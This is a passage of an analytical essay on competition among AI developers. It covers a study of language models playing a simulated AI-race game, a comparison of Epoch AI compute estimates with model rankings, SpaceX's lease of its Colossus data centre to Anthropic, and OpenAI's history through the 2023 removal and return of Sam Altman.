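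The averages hide how much individual people varied. At every level of risk, some people almost always chose Safe and others almost always chose Unsafe, while each model kept to a fairly narrow range of behaviour. When the researchers sorted the records into eleven typical patterns of play, people appeared in all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. People who shared the same rules and prize thus behaved very differently from one another, so in Latsis's terms the game has more than one exit. The earlier finding on risk attitudes means that a taste for gambling doesn't account for the differences.

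The opponent's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

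Results like these are weak evidence of how companies would behave. A model can produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run that full test on the seven models in the comparison, and they state that the game does not fully represent frontier developers.

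They also varied the description of the executive in charge of each simulated company, from very risk-averse to very willing to take risks. In the models they tested at all six levels, moving from the most risk-averse description to the least raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, with the payoffs and rules unchanged. The description works as an instruction to the model, so this result does not measure how much a real chief executive's character matters. But it does mean that researchers who simulate an AI race with language models can get almost any amount of racing they like by changing how they describe the executive.

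## Computing power, model rankings and SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Race models take each company's resources as given. For AI developers, compute is the resource that analysts can measure best. A structural account built on compute assumes that companies with more of it have better AI models, or at least better prospects, and that the distribution of compute stays fairly stable while companies make their decisions. Records from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of both assumptions.

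### Who uses the chips

The most detailed public figures come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In it, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own figure for its electrical capacity |
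| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo on Anthropic's capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its data centres in Memphis |

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI makes the Grok models. It was an independent company called xAI until Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026.

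Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains each calculation, though the calculations vary considerably in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling each year. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the first estimate.

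The figure for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. It comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival, especially when addressing its own investors. Epoch widened the error range for this reason. It then adjusted for Amazon's chips, which probably drew about half of Anthropic's power and do less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. This may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

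Google and Meta are hard to estimate because it is difficult to decide which of their chips to count. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch thinks 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the total (1.58 million H100e). Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, but it uses many of them to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch attributed roughly half to Meta's laboratory and called its estimate of that share "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI was the easiest to estimate because SpaceX has disclosed the chips in its two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Even so, the documentation gives its total as 635,000 H100e, while the announcement gives 615,000.

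These figures describe use, and a ranking by ownership would look very different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of what they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore competes with Anthropic and is also one of its main suppliers.

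### Comparing compute with model quality

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. The index has given equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability since Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it in October. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google's new model third, at 61.

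Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. For n companies, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders.

| Developer | Compute rank, December 2025 | Model rank, November 2026 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
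| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. For the top three companies alone, the coefficient is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5, because the company with the least compute of the three had the best model. For all five, it is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

The last two model ranks are less certain than the first three. Google was third in November, which leaves Meta and SpaceXAI in fourth and fifth place among these five companies, in an uncertain order. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Meta ahead in early September. On 10 November Musk was still preparing SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 4.8, and conceded that it was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. If SpaceXAI had nevertheless overtaken Meta, the squared differences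 would add up to 8 and the coefficient would be 0.6, so the doubt about the last two places changes little.

The small number of companies is a much bigger problem. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those would match the compute ranking at least as well as the actual one did, so chance alone would produce a coefficient of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. With three companies, half of all orders give −0.5 or lower, so the negative coefficient for the leaders is almost uninformative.

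The error ranges also leave the compute ranking uncertain. Those for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so heavily that either could have been first. If DeepMind was first, the coefficient for the top three drops to −1. If OpenAI was first but Anthropic had slightly more compute than DeepMind, which the ranges also allow, the coefficient rises to 0.5. Ranking all five developers by the chips they own, with OpenAI and Anthropic tied for last, gives a coefficient of about −0.56.

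Release timing matters at least as much. In early September Google ranked last of the five, and the same compute estimates gave a coefficient of only 0.2. Google had promised its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June and still had not released it. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best available model ranked tenth on the index. Google then released four models in seven weeks, and one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, held first place until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it. Release dates alone raised the coefficient to 0.7 in eleven weeks.

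The compute figures were also eleven months old by November. Some delay is reasonable, since a company trains a model before releasing it. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If those forecasts were right, the two companies had about the same compute when Anthropic took first place.

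### What else explains the ranking

Even a strong correlation would not show that compute produces good models, because developers with good models also earn more money to spend on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company roughly doubled its quarterly spending on compute soon afterwards.

Companies also divide their compute differently. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, which would be nearly 0.9 million H100e. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, which would be at least 0.6 million H100e. The gap between the two companies was probably smaller in research and training than in total compute.

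A model's rank also depends on how much computing it does during the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Claude Fable 5.2's clear lead in November depended on its highest setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

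Meta's record is the best evidence that a company can have the chips to train a leading model and still not produce one. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released. Meta then spent about $15 billion to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company, and recruited researchers from its rivals for a new laboratory. Epoch estimates that the compute available for Meta's frontier work roughly quadrupled over 2025.

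The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. *Life After Llama* noted that it was Meta's first AI model in a year. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that it scored 52 on the index used at the time, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Later versions scored 53 in July, 57 in August and 61 in September, when Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier.

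New staff and new chips arrived together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the recovery. But an analyst who looked only at Meta's compute in December 2025 could not have told whether the laboratory would recover or keep failing. To judge that, the analyst would have had to look inside the laboratory, as Latsis recommended for firms in general.

Developers may still need a lot of compute to compete at all, even if having the most does not put them first. That would fit the ranking of all five companies better than the ranking of the top three. But in early September, Moonshot and Z.AI, two Chinese developers that Epoch's estimates do not cover, both ranked above Google. A company with 1.58 million H100e can evidently fall behind one without a comparable supply of American chips, at least for a few months.

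### Spare chips in Memphis

Compute predicts some business decisions better than it predicts model quality. On 6 May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Their computing power is equivalent to 280,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of what Anthropic used in December.

SpaceX had more chips than its AI customers needed. It had built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok, but by May 2026 it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, according to an analyst's estimate in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. SpaceX had already paid for the building and the chips, so most of the rent would be profit. It was also preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and a famous AI customer would help persuade investors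 that SpaceX had a cloud business.

Anthropic had the opposite problem. Demand was growing so fast that it expected revenue of more than $10.9 billion in the second quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the first, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power*. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. In April Anthropic had signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, but that capacity would arrive over several years, while Colossus 1 was already running.

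According to SpaceX's filing for the share sale, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into service. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total over the three years. The annual rate of $15 billion was more than twice Anthropic's cloud compute spending in 2025.

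Because of the notice clause, however, either side could count on only about three months of the deal, worth $3.75 billion. Such a short commitment suits companies that need each other now but do not expect to trust each other for long.

SpaceX's later deal with Google shows how much buyers would pay for chips that were ready to use. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch thinks are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That price is roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, about three times the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch estimates Meta was paying under long contracts in late 2025. Google rented these chips from a competitor even though it owns more AI compute than any other company.

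### Why SpaceX would help a rival

SpaceX's surplus of computing power and Anthropic's shortage explain the lease. But in a race model such as Gan's, a developer that leases chips to a competitor helps the competitor finish sooner, which lowers the developer's own odds of winning the prize. The rent has to be high enough to compensate for those lower odds.

SpaceXAI had little to lose from the lease because it had the least compute of the five American developers and its models had fallen well behind. Grok 4.3 scores 38 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 61 for the later Grok 4.6 (*Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). A company with a poor chance of winning loses little by improving a rival's chances, and the billions of dollars a year from the lease were certain by comparison. SpaceX also kept plenty of compute. Epoch estimates that SpaceXAI still had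 about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, well above its total in December, because Colossus 2 had grown. In August, three months after the lease, Grok 4.6 drew level with OpenAI's best model on the index.

Grok's customers did not need the capacity in Colossus 1, but SpaceXAI's researchers could have used it. Calling the chips idle assumes that Musk preferred rent to a larger research effort. OpenAI puts hundreds of thousands of H100e into research without expecting immediate revenue from them. Meta, which also had far more chips than successful models, rebuilt its laboratory and gave it more compute. Meta's enormous advertising income made that choice easier to afford, so the comparison does not prove that SpaceX was free to do the same, but it does make it less likely that leasing was SpaceX's only viable option.

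### What Musk's hostility predicted

In February 2026 Musk had written that Anthropic was "evil" and "misanthropic" and that it hated Western civilisation. An analyst who relied on these statements would have expected him to leave the chips unused, use them for Grok or rent them to somebody else. A structural analysis that ignored them and considered SpaceX's unused capacity, its coming share sale and Anthropic's growth would have correctly predicted a deal.

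Supply and demand easily explain the lease in hindsight, but that success is less impressive than forecasting the deal in March would have been. Even Epoch, which follows compute contracts professionally, called the lease a "fascinating plot twist" in its May 2026 newsletter.

Supporters of an intention-based account can reply that Musk's beliefs had changed. Once the deal was public, he said of Anthropic that "nobody set off my evil detector", and in November he called Claude Opus 5.5 a "masterpiece". If he sincerely revised his opinion before signing, his aims and beliefs predict the lease as well as SpaceX's position does. But he announced his better opinion together with a contract worth billions of dollars to his company, and someone whose interests alone had changed would have said the same thing. Evidence that he had warmed to Anthropic before the negotiations began would help to distinguish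 the two explanations.

By Roytburg's account, Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's models did anything harmful to humanity. This is weak evidence that concern about AI's dangers still influenced him. A landlord interested only in rent would not discourage a tenant in this way, but SpaceX gave up nothing by announcing the condition. Its press release left the condition out, and Roytburg could not establish whether the contract contained it. The 90-day clause also let SpaceX end the lease without having to show that Anthropic had harmed anyone.

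Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is harder to dismiss as an explanation. SpaceX's position explains why it would lease out compute, but not why it leased to Anthropic rather than OpenAI, which was also buying compute as fast as it could. Musk was suing OpenAI's leaders at the time, and leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic earned money and strengthened OpenAI's closest competitor. By October, SpaceX's AI customers were Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). A leader who minds one rival's success much more than another's would choose customers like these. The 2013 race model leaves out this case.

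A landlord with no preference among AI developers might have ended up with the same tenants. Anthropic was growing fastest and had the most urgent need, and OpenAI had large supply contracts of its own. If SpaceX had refused a higher offer from OpenAI, that would settle whether it had a preference. The lease shows that Musk's dislike of Anthropic did not outweigh the money, but without such a test, it is unclear whether his dislike of OpenAI helped decide who got the chips.

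Investors considered Musk's character too. Gene Munster, a fund manager whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving for two years and attributed the other 20% to Musk's history of changing his mind. Munster's forecast combines the two accounts, since it bases the likely outcome on the companies' positions and the risk on Musk's temperament.

### Compute as a result of strategy

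The lease grew quickly, and by October Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, as Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reported. According to press accounts of the new terms, Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other.

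One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. SpaceX's filing does not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, citing a source with knowledge of the matter, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic was paying SpaceX more than the United States government did. Musk could insult Anthropic in February at no cost to his company, but by the autumn losing Anthropic's business would have cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue. The deal had therefore changed the incentives that a structural account would use to predict what he did next.

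This is a problem for any explanation that starts from the distribution of compute. Waltz could treat the distribution of military power as given because states change it slowly, but a developer can change its share of compute within weeks by signing a contract. SpaceX chose to lease out compute as well as develop models. Google chose to sell about half of its AI compute through its cloud business, including chips that help Anthropic compete with DeepMind. Meta's leaders chose how many chips to move from advertising to their laboratory. Epoch's table for December 2025 therefore reflects many earlier decisions, including some of the behaviour that a structural account is supposed to explain.

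An analyst can partly address this problem by measuring compute just before each decision and including the money a company could raise to buy more. On that measure, Anthropic's position in May 2026 was much stronger than its third place in December suggested, because its revenue allowed it to outbid others for available compute.

A developer can buy compute from other companies only while they have chips to give up. At the end of 2025, the five developers in Epoch's table together used less than half of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic used between 15 and 20% of it. In an illustration from Epoch, those two start with 20% and expand their compute a third faster than the world total each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Long before they reached 80%, a developer that wanted many more chips would have to take them from a direct competitor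 or wait for manufacturers to make them, and compute would constrain its choices far more tightly than it did in 2026.

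## OpenAI from its founding to the failed removal of its chief executive

OpenAI's history helps explain where several of the leading developers came from, and it includes three decisions on which the structural and intention-based accounts can differ. In 2015 its founders set up a nonprofit to compete with Google. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm to pay for compute. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later.

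Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business that enriched insiders. He wanted $150 billion in damages and an end to the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

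The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its purpose. But the case made many of the founders' private emails public, and several founders testified under oath. Each side chose emails that helped its case, and most witnesses had money or a reputation at stake. What the founders wrote at the time is usually better evidence of their aims than what they recalled in court.

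### A nonprofit to compete with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

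The same reasoning drives companies to race in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The founders also feared DeepMind in particular. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

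At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI's existence to a 2015 quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He testified that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). He gave this account eleven years later, as a plaintiff, and the emails confirm the fear of Google but not the quarrel.

An analyst who knew only the companies' positions in 2015 would probably not have predicted OpenAI. Google had the chips, the profits and many of the best researchers. A newcomer with none of these might have stayed out, or entered as an ordinary start-up and sold itself to a larger company, as DeepMind had done. OpenAI's founders instead set up a nonprofit, which cannot offer investors a return, and so cut themselves off from the money most likely to close the gap with Google. Musk knew how wide the gap was, and wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100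 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

A structuralist can answer that being a nonprofit helped OpenAI recruit. In early 2016 it offered new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI couldn't match that, but it could offer a mission that Google would have found hard to copy. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and in 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool".

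This explains why a small entrant might choose to be a charity, but not why anyone entered. It also depends on researchers caring enough about the mission to accept less money. The choice of legal form was still open three weeks before the launch, when Musk proposed an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. Mark Zuckerberg, who had far more money to spend on AI than OpenAI did, publicly called fears like Musk's "hysterical" and kept Facebook's AI research inside Facebook. Musk's fortune made OpenAI possible, but other people were as rich and did nothing similar, so his and Altman's beliefs better explain the founding.

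### Did the cost of compute force the change?

OpenAI's plans soon outgrew its donations. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that more chips had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, he said, and the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, had about 100,000.

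That August, OpenAI's software beat an elite human player at a video game. Sutskever testified that this victory led the founders to realise they needed a "big computer" and to discuss for-profit structures, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026). His emails show that he had made the case for compute two months earlier, so the victory probably prompted the founders to act on it.

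The founders had different aims but agreed that OpenAI needed more money for compute, which supports the structural account. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the new company. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that this could leave him with absolute control of AGI. Within ten minutes Musk ended the talks and told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. In December 2018, after he had left the board, he still told them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year to matter.

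They had several ways of paying for it, however:

| Source of money | What happened |
|---|---|
| A for-profit company under Musk's initial control | Talks collapsed in September 2017 over who would control AGI |
| Donations | Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions of dollars; Altman was sure only of tens of millions |
| A sale of digital tokens | Safety staff raised concerns in January 2018, and Musk refused to support it |
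| Attachment to Tesla, Musk's car company | Musk favoured it, but the other founders did not agree |
| A for-profit arm with capped returns | OpenAI adopted it in March 2019 |

Sutskever testified that joining Tesla "would kill a dream", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported. After the talks with Musk collapsed, OpenAI remained a pure nonprofit for 18 months despite its shortage of compute. It then launched a capped-profit arm, which let the first investors earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control.

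Compute therefore forced the change only on leaders who wanted to train frontier models. They had to find investors or a rich parent company, because donations were falling far short. But OpenAI's leaders had chosen to train such models. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that compute was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In her view, OpenAI could have pursued its mission without competing at the frontier.

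OpenAI's leaders had rejected that course in their 2018 charter, where they argued that policy work and safety advocacy would be insufficient and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. Leaders who agreed with Campbell would have faced the same chip prices but needed Microsoft much less.

### What Microsoft received

Once OpenAI had decided to work at the frontier, its need for compute weakened its bargaining position. In 2016 Microsoft had offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk replied that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition within days. Microsoft later invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

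In return, as Piedmont Exedra reported, Microsoft received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, a share of its profits and a say in major decisions that affected Microsoft's commercial use of the technology. The first agreements excluded technology developed after AGI. A restructuring in 2025 gave Microsoft rights to that technology and removed the cap on Microsoft's returns.

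David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, calculated that the 2023 terms would have given Microsoft $92 billion of the first $275 billion in returns and the nonprofit about $6 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit was also due the profits left over after that. The 2025 restructuring replaced these terms with shareholdings of 26% for the nonprofit and 27% for Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board still controls the company.

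Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door". Having made it, Microsoft could not easily let OpenAI fail, which mattered in November 2023.

### The split that produced Anthropic

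Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. By then, OpenAI had found a backer with enough compute. Researchers who cared only about having the best equipment would have stayed, so OpenAI's access to compute does not explain why this group left.

Anthropic's founders have presented the split as a disagreement over direction and safety. Sutskever's testimony also describes a struggle for control. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his questioning in October 2025, when a lawyer asked about a memo Sutskever had written two years earlier. In the memo, Sutskever reported that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair but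 admitted that he did not know exactly what they were.

Both explanations concern the aims of particular people, but they predict different behaviour from Anthropic. If its founders left to be more careful, the company should sometimes hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests, whereas if they mainly wanted to be in charge, it should compete much as OpenAI does. The split alone does not show which motive was stronger, since the same people could have had both.

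Anthropic, founded by people from OpenAI, faced the same cost of compute. It skipped the nonprofit stage and began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so it could take investors' money from the start. OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent Google from dominating AI, but within a few years Anthropic depended on Google for compute.

### Five days in November 2023

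OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. The board's six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. McCauley testified that when she joined, she had thought the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. On Friday 17 November the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman and also removed Brockman from the board. Publicly, they said only that Altman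 had not been "consistently candid" with them. McCauley later testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior staff had raised concerns.

Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new subsidiary by the next day. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft promised to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. In a letter on Monday, staff including Sutskever demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman. The letter had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day.

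The employees had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive also led the investors' efforts to bring him back, while some venture funds explored legal action against the board. Altman returned on 22 November.

### Compute and shares against a vote

The structural explanation is that the people who controlled compute and shares had more power than the people who held formal authority. The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make his staff stay. OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

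Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable because it would let 700 people move together and keep their pay and access to a supercomputer, which a group that size cannot normally do. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Nadella testified that Microsoft expected to spend nearly $25 billion on absorbing them and matching their pay and shares, or about $32 million per person if spread over all 770 employees.

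The offer also reduced what the board could achieve by holding out, because Altman would have carried on building AI with most of the same people inside Microsoft, beyond the nonprofit's reach. Even directors who distrusted him completely could conclude that it was better to have him back under some oversight. Toner's testimony supports this reading. She told the court that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission and gave Altman much more leverage, as Luciano-Adams reported.

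Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, but McCauley recalled that Nadella wanted things restored to how they had been, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. The structural explanation does not depend on whose account is right, because the job offer would have put pressure on the board even if Nadella had asked for nothing.

### Loyalty and a poor explanation

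Microsoft might have acted differently if the board had explained its decision. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's first concern was whether fraud, a security risk or some other misconduct lay behind the dismissal, and Nadella never got a clear answer. He would have found it much harder to hire Altman if the board had just shown that Altman was dishonest. The directors had a 52-page memo on Altman's honesty but did not publish it.

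Publishing the memo might not have persuaded anyone, however. Sutskever had got most of its screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. When the staff revolted, Murati took their side.

Loyalty and anger also played a part. The employees wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", as the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had not expected them to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the revolt was less obvious beforehand than a structural explanation makes it look now.

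We cannot tell from the signatures how much the share sale mattered, since most employees had both a financial and a personal reason to want Altman back. According to Sarkari Forms, Campbell testified that she signed for a third reason, which was her fear that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she thought safety would matter even less. She shared the aim of safety that OpenAI's structure was supposed to protect, but Microsoft's offer led her to side against the board.

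Sutskever testified that he came to fear the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. His change of mind mattered less than it may seem, because only four directors remained after the dismissals and the three outsiders could still outvote him. Those three were still refusing to resign on Monday night, so something must have changed their minds too.

The directors were also not quite in a single-exit situation, because a board that cared less about keeping OpenAI alive might have let the staff leave. At a meeting with the executives, Toner said that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Over the weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

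The distribution of compute and shares explains the reversal of Altman's dismissal much better than it explains the dismissal itself. Nothing in OpenAI's position required the board to dismiss a successful chief executive during a share sale, and Sutskever, who owned shares himself, testified that he had not been worried about losing them. The directors' beliefs about Altman explain why they acted. Loyalty to Altman strengthened the staff's threat to leave, but the board could have waited much more easily if the staff had not had a well-equipped place to go.

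The crisis also shows selection working inside a company, since OpenAI survived but three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left. Microsoft made 13 or 14 suggestions for their successors, but all were passed over at first, and Nadella admitted that he could have done nothing if the board had ignored him. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon. He said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

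### How quarrels became competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are three of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared Google, and some of its researchers later founded Anthropic because they had fallen out with OpenAI's leadership. Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, after failing to get control of OpenAI. Sutskever and Murati have since left OpenAI to found their own companies. Race models take the number of competitors as given, and most predict more danger as it rises. But in this case, people's aims and quarrels helped to determine that number.

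Intentions could also have reduced the number of competitors. In the 2018 charter, OpenAI's leaders promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared their values and came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The merger proposed in November 2023 would also have removed a competitor. Gan's model cannot represent either event because its companies choose only how fast to go.

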